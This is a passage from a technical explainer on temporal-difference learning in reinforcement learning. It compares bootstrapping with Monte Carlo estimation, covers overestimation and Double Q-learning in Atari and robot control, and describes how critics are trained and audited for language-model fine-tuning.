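TD's advantage depends on the accuracy of the later estimate. If the bad position's estimate were wrongly 0.30, TD would pull the new position's estimate toward 0.30. Statisticians call an error that remains after averaging over luck *bias*, and the scatter that luck produces *variance*. Relying on other estimates gives TD some bias but lowers its variance.

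The bias is large in Sutton's counter-case, where players who reach the bad position from the new one always win, so the new position's true value is 1. After five such games, Monte Carlo estimation raises the new position's estimate from 0.50 to 0.70, while TD lowers it to 0.34, assuming that the new position is too rare for these wins to change the bad position's estimate much. If the chance of winning were really 10%, the probability of five wins in a row would be only 1 in 100,000. But TD updates the new position's estimate using only the estimate for the bad position, not the results of those games.

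The state is defined wrongly because it leaves out how the player got to the bad position. If "the bad position, reached from the new one" were a separate state, its estimate would rise toward 1 and TD would pass that value back to the new position. In noughts and crosses, the marks on the board are enough to define the state if the opponent's moves depend only on the board, but in many card games the visible cards are not, because earlier play can reveal what an opponent holds. Sutton concedes that such problems hurt TD more than methods that learn from outcomes, but expects the order of states to help more often than it misleads.

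### Sutton's random walk

To test this expectation, Sutton used a row of seven states, A to G. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. Ending at G gives a return of 1 and ending at A gives 0, so the true value of a state is the chance of finishing at G from there. Each inner state's value is the average of its neighbors' values, so the values rise in steps of 1/6, from 1/6 at B to 5/6 at F.

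Sutton generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and tried seven settings of λ, from 0 (pure bootstrapping) to 1 (observed returns). He measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the five estimates and the true values, averaged over the 100 sets.

In the first experiment, Sutton added up the corrections from all ten walks before applying them, and presented the same walks repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing. The error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. A later *Erratum* replaced the graph of these results. The new graph's error scale runs only from 0.19 to 0.25, and each point has a standard error of about 0.01. Guessing 0.5 for every state would give an error of about 0.24, so ten walks contain little information, and even the best setting improved only modestly on that guess.

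On average, only six of the ten walks reach B. With λ = 1, the estimate for B settles at the average outcome that followed visits to B, so it depends on about six results, each a 0 or a 1. With λ = 0, it settles at the fraction of moves from B that led to C, multiplied by the estimate for C. The estimate for C also uses walks that passed through C without reaching B.

In the second experiment, Sutton presented each training set only once. He started all the estimates at 0.5, updated them after every walk, and tried a range of step sizes. Again, λ = 1 gave the worst estimates, even with its best step size, but this time the best λ was about 0.3.

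Pure bootstrapping did worse here because it passes information back slowly. TD(λ) can apply each TD error to earlier states as well as to the state that the walk has just left. It multiplies the correction by λ for the state one step earlier, by λ² for the state two steps earlier, and so on. Suppose the first walk goes from D to E to F and ends at G. All the estimates are 0.5, so the first two moves produce no error, and the last produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the estimates become:

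| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| λ = 0.3 | 0.505 | 0.515 | 0.550 |
| λ = 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| True value | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 |

With λ = 0, this walk doesn't change E's estimate, and the outcome affects it only after another walk moves from E to F. With λ = 1, D's estimate rises as much as F's, although half of all walks from D end on the left. Setting λ to 0.3 lets the outcome change earlier states' estimates at once, but keeps the effect on distant states small. When the same walks are repeated many times, the delay no longer matters, which is why λ = 0 performed best in the first experiment. Sutton adds that updating the states of a walk in reverse order would also remove the delay, but the agent would have to store the walk.

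The figure of 0.3 is specific to this problem. Sutton also picked the best step size for each λ by comparing the results with the true values, which is impossible when nobody knows them.

### Why the best fit to past games predicts worse

In the first experiment, every setting of λ below 1 produced estimates closer to the true values than λ = 1 did. This is puzzling because, with repeated presentation, the λ = 1 method finds the estimates with the smallest squared error on the outcomes in the training set.

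Suppose, for example, that 20 recorded games each pass through the bad position once, with 2 wins and 18 losses. Only one of these games, a win, reached the bad position through the new one. Monte Carlo estimation, applied repeatedly to this record, settles at 1 for the new position, which matches that game's result exactly. TD(0) settles at 2/20 = 0.10 for both positions, which misses that result by 0.90.

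The chance of winning the next game from the new position is 10%. A prediction of 1, which fit the old game perfectly because that game was a lucky win, has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 1² = 0.90. A prediction of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

Sutton proved a general version of this result. With repeated presentation of the training data, TD(0) converges to the estimates that would be exactly right if the frequencies in the data were the true probabilities. These are the *maximum-likelihood* estimates, which come from the process that would make the observed data most probable. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, for example, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7. The theorem requires linearly independent features and a small enough step size. In Sutton's version, TD(0) updates the weights after each full pass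 through the training set.

An agent could also calculate these estimates directly, by counting how often each state follows each other state and solving the resulting equations. With 1,000 states, this requires a table of up to a million counts, and solving the equations can take on the order of a billion arithmetic operations. TD(0) reaches the same answer while storing only 1,000 estimates.

Maximum likelihood is only one meaning of "best". Someone who takes a coin from ordinary change has good reason to put the chance of heads near 0.5, even after seven heads in ten. Sutton acknowledges that such prior knowledge can change the best estimate. The theorem also applies only when the same data are presented repeatedly. Sutton suggests that it helps explain why TD learns faster from a single pass, because each step then moves toward a better final answer, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

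### Bias and variance in choosing λ

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two extremes. An observed return has no bias, but it has high variance because it adds up random rewards over the whole run. The one-step target has low variance but some bias, which shrinks as the estimates improve. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes the same trade-off for the model's critic.

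Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, examine a more exact version that Kearns and Singh derived in 2000. It concerns an agent that collects k rewards before it uses an estimate, and that draws n such samples from every state in each round of updates. The largest error after a round is then bounded by

sampling error in the k rewards + γᵏ × largest error before the round

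A larger k shrinks the second term but usually increases the first, so the best update length gets shorter as the estimates improve.

Pan and Schölkopf argue that this account is incomplete because it leaves out the randomness in which state the agent reaches after k steps and the noise already in that state's estimate. For example, if all the estimates start at their true values, TD has no bias to remove, but each round of updates adds noise, which later rounds pass on to other states. The total variance is not obviously lower than that of Monte Carlo estimation.

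They prove that TD's variance in the long run never exceeds that of Monte Carlo estimation with the same number of samples per state, though in the worst case it is no lower. They also show that several short updates produce no more variance than one long update that uses the same amount of experience.

An experiment on a ring of eight states produces this worst case. The agent always moves to the next state on the ring. On each move it chooses at random between actions that give rewards of +1/4 and −1/4, so every true value is zero. With γ = 0.99 and eight samples per state, the Monte Carlo estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.63. TD ends with the same error whether it uses updates of 4, 16 or 64 steps. All eight samples from a given state lead to the same later state, so their targets all include the same estimate, and averaging them can't reduce that estimate's noise.

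Pan and Schölkopf then gave the agent a 25% chance of staying where it was. The extra randomness *reduced* TD's error because the samples now ended in different states, whose estimates contained partly independent noise, and averaging them canceled some of it. The Monte Carlo error stayed the same because the rewards don't depend on the state. The usual trade-off also returned, with longer updates learning faster but ending with more variance.

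### One checkout page for a hundred web pages

The ring experiment uses fresh samples in each round. Agents and analysts often have a fixed set of recorded runs instead, and TD can then gain a great deal by combining those runs. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) explains when this gain is large.

The introductory example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees one version at random and either leaves or clicks through to a checkout page, which is the same for everyone. Some of those who reach the checkout page buy the product, and each purchase gives a reward of 1. The value of a page version is the fraction of its visitors who buy.

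Suppose that 1,000 visitors see each version, 5% of them click, and 10% of those who reach the checkout buy. The true value of each version is then 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which means about five sales per version. Monte Carlo estimation divides each version's own sales by 1,000. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.0022, or 45% of the true value, so a version with seven sales may be no better than one with three.

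TD estimates the checkout page's value from everyone who reaches it, about 5,000 people from all 100 versions. It then multiplies this estimate by each version's click rate. The standard deviation falls to about 0.0007, or 14% of the true value, and the squared error is 9.6 times lower than with Monte Carlo estimation. Since squared error is inversely proportional to the number of visitors, Monte Carlo estimation would need 9.6 times as many visitors to match TD.

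Cheikhi and Russo call this sharing of data *trajectory pooling*, a trajectory being the record of one run. For a starting state s and a later state s′, they define C(s, s′) as the share of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. The checkout page gets 1% of its visitors from any one version, so C is 0.01. They then average these shares over all the states that can follow s, including s itself:

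C(s) = Σ μ(s′) C(s, s′)

The weight μ(s′) is larger when runs from s visit s′ often and when much of the randomness in the final result arises there. The weights add up to 1. In the shop, the purchase decision accounts for about 90.45% of the variance and the first click for the other 9.55%. The share is 1 at a version's own page and 0.01 at the purchase decision, so C(s) is 0.0955 × 1 + 0.9045 × 0.01 ≈ 0.1045.

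They prove that as the number of runs grows, TD's mean squared error divided by that of Monte Carlo estimation approaches exactly C(s). Here the ratio is 0.1045, or about 1/9.6, as in the direct calculation. Because C(s) is an average of shares, it can't exceed 1, so in this limit TD with a table is never less accurate than Monte Carlo estimation, as long as the state contains everything that matters.

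The shop example can easily violate that condition. If one version falsely promises a discount, for example, perhaps only 2% of the visitors it sends to the checkout buy. With a click rate of 0.05, its true value is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, but TD still multiplies the click rate by an overall purchase rate of almost 10% and gives an estimate near 0.005. With more visitors, the estimate becomes more precise but stays wrong. The same failure occurs in Sutton's counter-case, where TD valued the new position using the results of other games that reached the bad position.

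### Differences between states

An agent can choose between two actions by comparing their values, so the difference between the values often matters more than either value. TD also helps with estimating this difference, because if both actions lead to the same later state, their estimates share the estimate for that state, and the error in that shared estimate can cancel when the agent subtracts one value from the other.

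The effect is clearest with only two versions of the web page. Each version supplies half of the checkout visitors, so there is much less pooling, and TD's squared error for either value is only about 1.8 times lower than Monte Carlo estimation's. But if both versions have the same click rate, an error in the checkout estimate raises or lowers both values equally, so TD's squared error for the difference between them is about 10 times lower than Monte Carlo's.

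In longer problems, the gain depends on how soon the runs cross. Cheikhi and Russo define the *crossing time* H of two states as the expected number of steps before a run from one and a run from the other have visited a common state. They pair the possible runs in whatever way makes the runs cross soonest. The two runs can visit the common state at different times. If one reaches it on its third step and the other on its fifth, they cross on the fifth.

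After many runs, the squared error of TD's estimate of the difference in value between the two states is at most proportional to the crossing time, H. The squared error of the Monte Carlo estimate is at least proportional to the remaining length of the runs, T, if no run visits both states. If the two states also occur equally often and have the same expected remaining length, and each step adds the same variance, the bounds differ by a factor of at least T/H. With 120 steps remaining and a crossing time of 3, TD's squared error is at most one-fortieth of Monte Carlo's.

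Cheikhi and Russo tested this in a simulation whose states are arranged in layers of five. Each run moves from one layer to the next, with randomly chosen transition probabilities, and collects a noisy reward at each step. They gave both methods 2,000 runs at a time and repeated the comparison 10,000 times. When the runs lasted 120 steps, TD's squared error was about 5 times lower than the other method's for the value of a starting state, and up to 100 times lower for the difference in value between two starting states.

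The factor of 5 matches the number of states in each layer. If the runs start equally often in all five states of the first layer, about a fifth of the visits to any later state come from a given starting state, so C(s) is about 1/5. The larger factor comes from the difference in crossing time. As Cheikhi and Russo lengthened the runs, the Monte Carlo error for the difference grew in proportion to run length, while TD's error stayed constant. In runs of more than about 20 steps, TD estimated the difference more accurately than either of the two values.

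### When the gain disappears

In a second simulation in the same paper, Cheikhi and Russo varied the point at which paths from different starting states joined. All runs lasted 20 steps. The later the paths joined, the smaller TD's advantage became. When they joined only at the end, TD and Monte Carlo gave identical estimates, because each later state could be reached from only one starting state and TD could not use data from runs that began elsewhere. The advantage also disappears in tasks that last only one step, because the first target is already the final outcome.

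How a designer defines the states can have the same effect. If the shop records "checkout, reached from version 37" as a separate state for each version, no two versions share a state before the end. TD then behaves like Monte Carlo estimation and loses its advantage. But separate states are safer, because they would reveal the version with the false discount. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how an agent should learn from its data which parts of the past it can safely ignore.

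### From tables to large networks

This question matters more in large games, where most positions never recur exactly. In a table with a separate entry for each position, few entries would pool data from more than one game, except those near the start of the game. A neural network's shared parameters can pool data from thousands of games with similar prospects, but they can also merge positions that only look alike. The theorem on pooling applies only to tables, and with linear features TD can end up less accurate than Monte Carlo estimation.

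The policy also stays fixed in all these problems, so none of the recorded runs come from an earlier, weaker policy. Pan and Schölkopf assume that the agent can draw independent samples from every state. They leave open whether their results hold for the consecutive, related states an agent meets in ordinary play.

The simulations also test the estimates under the same conditions that produced the training data, so they show only whether a method limits errors caused by chance variation in the data. Pooling doesn't remove an accidental correlation like the one in CoinRun, because the coin is also beside the wall in the maximum-likelihood process for those training levels.

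## Checking the value estimates of large networks

Researchers can calculate true values exactly in a small random walk, but not in a video game or a half-written mathematical argument. They can still measure them in those cases, because a true value is an average of returns. Such measurements show that agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value tend to overestimate that value. They also suggest that the standard critics used to train language models in 2026 often learn how hard a problem is, but much less about whether a particular answer is likely to end up correct.

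### Measuring a true value by repeated runs

To check a value estimate, a researcher resets the environment to the state in question, lets the agent's policy act until the run ends, and records the return. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the estimate with the average return, which measures the true value.

The average return used to check a value estimate has sampling error. If the return is 1 or 0 and the true value is p, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5, this is about 0.11 after 20 runs and 0.03 after 256. Even a critic that correctly estimated 0.5 would differ from the 20-run result by about 0.09 on average, so part of any reported error may come from sampling.

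A check that takes less computation is to compare the estimate at each state in the agent's ordinary runs with the single return that followed. Each comparison is very noisy, but the average difference over thousands of states shows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average. If half the estimates are 0.3 too high and the other half 0.3 too low, the average difference is zero.

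The results of both kinds of audit apply only to the policy, environment and opponents that produced the runs. The CoinRun critic would probably have passed an audit on its training levels, although its estimates were wrong once the coin moved. An audit can also miss rare mistakes. If the agent misjudges one state in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 states has a 61% chance of including no misjudged states. For example, the Go program KataGo estimated a high chance of winning in some unusual positions that it went on to lose, and researchers found these positions by deliberately searching for them.

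### Why the best-looking action is usually overrated

Suppose an agent has ten possible moves in a game, each of which wins 30% of the time, and has tried each one 20 times. By luck, some moves will have won more than six times and others fewer. On average, the move with the best record will have won about 46% of its trials. Each move's estimate is right on average, but the highest estimate is far too high because taking the maximum selects the luckiest move.

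The same thing happens with other kinds of noise. If ten actions have a true value of 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. With two actions it averages 0.56, so the overestimate grows with the number of actions.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the errors don't have to be random. Suppose all m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have an average square of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least

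√(C/(m − 1))

For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is one third, and it occurs when nine estimates are one third too high and the tenth is 3 too low. Any other pattern of errors makes the highest estimate too high by more than one third.

They illustrated this with an example involving no luck. In each state, ten actions had the same true value, which varied smoothly from state to state. For each action, they fitted a curve to the exact true values at some of the states, leaving out different states for different actions. The curves were slightly wrong in different places, so the highest of the ten was above the true value almost everywhere. Making the curves flexible enough to pass through every known point increased the overestimation, because they then swung further from the true values between those points. Neural networks are also very flexible, so fitting the training data better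 doesn't necessarily prevent overestimation.

Q-learning passes these errors back to earlier states, because its target is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. Suppose all true values are zero, γ is 0.99, and each state has ten actions, whose estimates scatter around their targets with a standard deviation of 1. In the last state before the end, the highest estimate averages 1.54. One step earlier, the targets are 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 too high, so the highest estimate averages 1.52 + 1.54 = 3.06. One step before that, it averages 4.57.

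When value estimates are stored in a table, their random errors shrink as the agent gains experience, which is why Q-learning still converges under the conditions that Watkins and Dayan set. A network keeps producing new errors because every update also shifts the estimates for other states. Uneven errors are harmful because they can make a poor action look better than a good one. If all the estimates were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose the same actions.

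### The double estimator and the Atari audits

One remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and value it with another. In the example with ten moves, suppose the agent plays a second set of 20 games with each move. It picks the move with the best record in the first set but estimates its value from the second. The move was probably lucky in the first set, but that luck doesn't affect the second, where the move wins 30% of the time on average.

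*Double Q-learning*, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, applies this idea to two tables of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. Each experience updates only one of them, chosen at random. When the agent updates Q₁, the target is

r + γQ₂(s′, a*)

where a* is the action with the highest Q₁ value in the next state. When it updates Q₂, the roles are reversed. The method can err in the other direction. If one move really wins 40% of the time and the other nine win 30%, the first set of games will sometimes favor one of the nine. The value from the second set then averages less than 0.40, so the agent underestimates its best option.

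In 2015 van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether overestimation mattered in practice for the deep Q-network (DQN), which had learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN computes its targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for 10,000 steps at a time. Their variant, Double DQN, uses the main network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value, and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

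The audit compared the average of the highest value estimates in each state, taken over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps, with the average discounted return that the best policy from training actually collected from each state it visited. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew so large that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell when this growth began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns.

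These versions of the games were deterministic (the same actions always led to the same result), so chance in the environment can't explain the overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues considered the setting favorable to Q-learning for that reason.

Double DQN also played better in most games. The table gives the median score over the 49 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score.

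| Starting positions | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game, after a short random wait | 93.5% | 114.7% | not reported |
| Taken from a human expert's games | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |

The second test is harder for an agent that has only memorized a good sequence of actions, because it starts from positions that a human reached. The first test lasts 5 minutes and the second 30, so the rows are not directly comparable. The more accurate method did better overall in both tests, but results varied by game. The score rose from about 18,300 to 48,400 in Road Runner but fell from about 8,300 to 4,100 in Centipede, and DQN already played Pong very well even though its value estimates were slightly too high.

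Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation. They compared its value estimates with the returns that followed in 57 Atari games, and the estimates were too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. They attribute this to the target network, which is a delayed copy of the main network and so tends to share its errors.

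Their own method trains two sets of estimates on different samples of experience, each using the other to compute its targets. In its basic form, the two share all but the last layer of the network. This version reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved play in 47. Its overall score, an average over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher than Double DQN's. Using two separate networks lowered the estimates further, often to below the true values, but improved the score by only 23%. Storing the training data for the two networks separately as well reduced overestimation again but made play substantially worse.

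Accuracy and good play therefore don't always improve together. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that separating the estimates has side effects on training. For example, each network has to learn useful features by itself, and when experience is stored separately for each network, it has less to learn from.

### Current methods for robot control

Robot control usually involves continuous actions, such as the force at each joint, so the agent can't list every action and take the maximum value. Instead, one network, the actor, learns to choose actions to which another network, the critic, assigns high values. This has much the same effect as taking the maximum, because the actor learns to favor actions whose values the critic overestimates.

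A common countermeasure, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. For a fixed action and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate averages 0.56 below the truth, which offsets some of the upward bias from the actor. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that overestimation persists in such methods and that researchers disagree about what to do next. Some want more cautious estimates, while others blame poor performance on weak guidance from the critic and want greedier estimates.

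General techniques for stabilizing neural networks can work better than corrections aimed at the maximum. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) trained agents with 64 combinations of techniques on 14 simulated robot tasks. They measured overestimation by comparing the critic's estimates with the average return of five runs from the same state and action. Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose. Agents that already used such general techniques often did worse with clipped double Q-learning than without it. But the best choice depended on the task, and layer normalization did very poorly on one of the two sets of tasks.

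Recent systems combine several measures to limit the critic's errors. *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method that commonly uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Each update computes targets from the critic's own estimates, so many updates can compound its errors. FlashSAC therefore makes only two updates for every 1,024 new steps of experience and compensates with larger networks and larger batches of data. It also limits the size of the network's weights, internal signals and gradients so that an unfamiliar state can't produce an extreme estimate. On more than 60 tasks, it trained faster and reached higher final performance than the methods it was compared with, which is indirect evidence that the critic was accurate enough to be useful.

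Another approach predicts a distribution of returns and discards the highest values before computing the target. In *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026), keeping those values made performance substantially worse. Overestimation is therefore still a practical problem, although designers now have many ways to limit it.

### Why underrated actions stay underrated

An agent keeps trying an action it overrates, which corrects the estimate, but it may never return to one it underrates. Suppose an agent with a step size of 0.1 rates an action at 0.8 when its true value is 0.5. After 11 tries, the overestimate has shrunk from 0.3 to about 0.09 on average.

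Suppose the other move has a true value of 0.6, but some early losses have left its estimate at 0.3. It too needs about 11 plays to recover to the same degree. The first move's estimate settles near 0.5, so an agent that always takes the higher-rated move will never play the other one. If the agent instead picks a move at random 10% of the time, it plays the underrated move in 5% of games, and the 11 plays take about 220 games. An estimate that is too low therefore takes 20 times as long to correct as one that is too high by the same amount.

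Some optimism helps an agent explore, but overestimation can still do harm. Many exploration methods add a bonus to actions the agent has rarely tried, which makes it test them, and the bonus shrinks as it learns more. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this optimism from the errors in DQN, which appear after the estimates have been updated and don't necessarily favor actions that need testing. In a large network, bootstrapping can also spread an overestimate to many earlier states before the agent tries the action and discovers the error.

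Using the lower of two critics' estimates can make the opposite problem worse. The estimates tend to differ most for unfamiliar actions. If they are 0.50 and 0.52 for a familiar action, the agent uses 0.50. If they are 0.40 and 0.80 for an unfamiliar one, the agent uses 0.40, even though their average, 0.60, is higher than either estimate for the familiar action. The agent may then avoid the action it needs to learn about. Soft Actor-Critic counteracts this by rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. FlashSAC also applies the same random disturbance for several steps, so that the robot continues an unusual movement and reaches states it wouldn't otherwise see.

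### Training a language model with and without a critic

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to improve how language models solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks on a computer. The state, called a *prefix*, is the prompt plus all the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). In the simplest setting, a program checks the finished answer and gives a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the reward is not discounted. The true value of a prefix is then the probability that the model reaches a correct answer from there.

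Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a critic to estimate this probability at every token. If the critic's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 after an arithmetic mistake, PPO can penalize only the tokens that contain the mistake. PPO raises or lowers each token's probability according to its advantage, and discourages any single update from changing it too much. The critic is often as large as the language model, so training it takes a lot of memory and compute.

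Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and their average reward replaces the value estimate. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The original method also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training discourages a correct step in a wrong answer as much as the mistake itself. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

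Groups also use computing time that could go to other problems. With a critic, a batch of 1,024 answers can cover 1,024 problems, but with groups of 16 it can cover only 64. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared batches of equal size. The updates were noisier when each problem had eight answers than when the batch covered eight times as many problems with one answer each.

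An inaccurate critic doesn't necessarily push the language model in the wrong direction. Suppose the critic's estimate for a prefix is 0.2 too low, and PPO subtracts it from the final reward. The advantage of every possible next token is then 0.2 too high. The model can't make every token more likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so on average the error cancels and only adds noise. But if the advantage also depends on the critic's estimates for later prefixes, which vary with the chosen token, errors in those estimates can favor one token over another. Averaging over more answers doesn't remove this bias.

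### Audits of language-model critics

Value estimates for prefixes are easy to check because a language model can continue the same text any number of times. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 prefixes from answers to roughly 1,000 mathematical problems. They had a small model continue each prefix 20 times and measured the average absolute difference between the estimate and the share of correct answers. They kept the language model fixed while training the critic, so the critic didn't have to adjust to a changing policy.

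| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Group average, 40 answers per problem | 0.164 |
| PPO critic on unseen data, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| PPO critic on unseen data, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| PPO critic on its training data, λ = 0.95 | 0.158 |
| PPO critic on its training data, λ = 1 | 0.152 |

On unseen data, the critic was no better than the group average, which gives every prefix of every answer to a problem the same value. Its estimates also stayed close to that average. The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the group average came from 40 answers to the same problem. A critic that matches it on a new problem has learned to estimate difficulty. This is useful, but it doesn't provide the evaluations of individual steps that are the main reason for training a critic. The small improvement on training data may partly reflect overfitting to those answers, which also affected an early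 value network for the Go program AlphaGo.

Judging a problem's difficulty may not require a large critic. Choi and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict a language model's success rate on a problem from the model's internal signals. They checked the predictions on new problems against the model's average success rate over eight answers. The formula was competitive with a separately trained critic as large as the language model, and often more accurate. However, it could also use signals from a complete answer, which the critic didn't have.

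A critic can estimate value more accurately if it has other answers for comparison. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the critic other answers to the same problem, normally one correct and one wrong, each labelled as such. The language model is never given these answers or their labels. To check the critics' estimates, Liang and colleagues generated 256 continuations from each prefix. At the last position they examined, the mean squared error was about 0.15 for the ordinary PPO critic and about 0.05 for the critic given the extra answers. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25.

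They also took prefixes from successful and failed answers and checked how often each critic rated the successful one higher. At the final position, the better-informed critic did so about 94% of the time and the PPO critic 78%. In another test, each critic had to pick the most promising of several partial answers to the same problem, so knowing which problems were hard did not help. On a scale where random choice scores zero, the better-informed critic scored about 50% at the final position and the PPO critic about 15%.

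The PPO critic was especially poor at tracking progress within an answer. During the two most common kinds of reasoning step, changes in its estimates were almost uncorrelated with changes in the measured success rate. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that such critics mostly learn an average for the problem. Even for the better-informed critic, the correlation was only about 0.2.

The larger of the two trained language models scored 51.6% on five sets of competition mathematics problems with the new critic, against 47.9% with ordinary PPO and 48.3% with GRPO. Removing the labels from the example answers, or showing two answers with the same outcome, erased most of the gain. The audits used problems from the training data, so they don't show how accurate the critic would be on new problems.

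Other kinds of extra information can also help. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a model to fill in Sudoku grids one cell at a time and showed the solved grid only to the critic. This gave the largest improvement among their tasks. Without the solution, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself before it can tell whether a move was good. They also propose mixing the critic's estimate with the group average, in proportions set by how well the mixture predicts the observed rewards, so that a critic that predicts poorly has little influence.

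### Why these methods bootstrap so little

The Atari methods depend on bootstrapping, but many recent methods for language models use Monte Carlo estimation, training the critic on the final reward alone. One reason is that the answers are long. When λ is below 1, the final reward's influence on an early token's target shrinks by a factor of λ for every token in between. With λ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens to go, the reward's weight is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so almost all of the target comes from the critic's own later estimates, which may be wrong.

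Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, demonstrated the danger on 1,460 mathematical problems that their model could already solve, so a sound method should reach a success rate near 100%. When they trained the critic with λ = 0.99, progress was unstable, yet the critic's *explained variance*, a common measure of its accuracy, quickly came close to 1. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect fit to the targets and 0 for a critic that does no better than a constant guess.

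The measure was misleading because the targets contained the critic's own estimates. If every answer continuing from a prefix fails, but the critic rates that prefix and the next few at 0.9, the bootstrapped target for the first prefix is also close to 0.9 and the critic appears accurate. Small TD errors show only that neighboring estimates agree. An audit has to compare the estimates with returns that the agent actually received.

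When Qi and colleagues used the final reward as the critic's target, training became faster and more stable, and explained variance became a more meaningful measure. They also found that ordinary critics sometimes predicted values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible for a probability, and that restricting estimates to the valid range helped. Their complete method outperformed an existing critic-based method on a set of about 40,000 problems. It matched or exceeded a group-based method while using one answer per problem instead of 16.

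They did not abandon bootstrapping altogether. To compute the advantages for the language model, they set λ according to the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(cL)

where L is the number of tokens and c is a constant. The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about e^(−1/c) for any long answer. With their choice of c = 0.4 it is about 8%. Using λ = 1 for the advantages was also stable but slower. By contrast, Liang and colleagues and Venkatraman and colleagues set λ to 1 for both the critic's targets and the advantages. Chen and colleagues' benchmark gives modest support for this choice of targets, since the critic was slightly more accurate with λ = 1 than with λ = 0.95.

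The structure of text may be another reason, although this is an inference that none of these experiments tests directly. In small problems, TD learning gained most by pooling experience from runs that passed through the same state. In text, the state is the prefix, meaning all the text so far, so two answers that differ in one early word can never reach the same state again. If a table stored a separate value for each prefix, bootstrapping would have no experience to pool. A neural network can still treat similar prefixes alike, but it has to learn which differences matter.

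Numca, one of Chen and colleagues' methods, fits this explanation. It treats partial answers as the same state if they have produced the same numbers so far, and averages the final rewards of all answers that reached that state. On the mathematical problems, its error was 0.136, compared with 0.164 for the group average. On science questions, where intermediate numbers are rare, its error was 0.217, about the same as the group average's 0.215.

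### When a critic is worth its cost

Whether a critic improves training depends partly on how much data goes into each update. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The rest used two simulated control tasks: Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, in which it makes a two-legged figure run. In these experiments, PPO usually did better when each update used few episodes, and GRPO caught up as the number grew.

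Their explanation is that larger batches average out noise but leave bias unchanged. They describe the direction of an update by two numbers. The first, a, is how closely the average update points in the ideal direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The second, ν, measures the noise. With B runs per update, the expected match is approximately

a/√(1 + ν/B)

In an invented example, a bootstrapping critic has a = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a group average has a = 1 and ν = 400. With 25 runs per update, the critic's match is 0.36 and the group average's is 0.24. With 10,000 runs, the critic's match is 0.80 and the group average's is 0.98. The two matches are equal at about 433 runs. In the control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could measure the ideal direction closely, the formula predicted the match at other batch sizes with a typical error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

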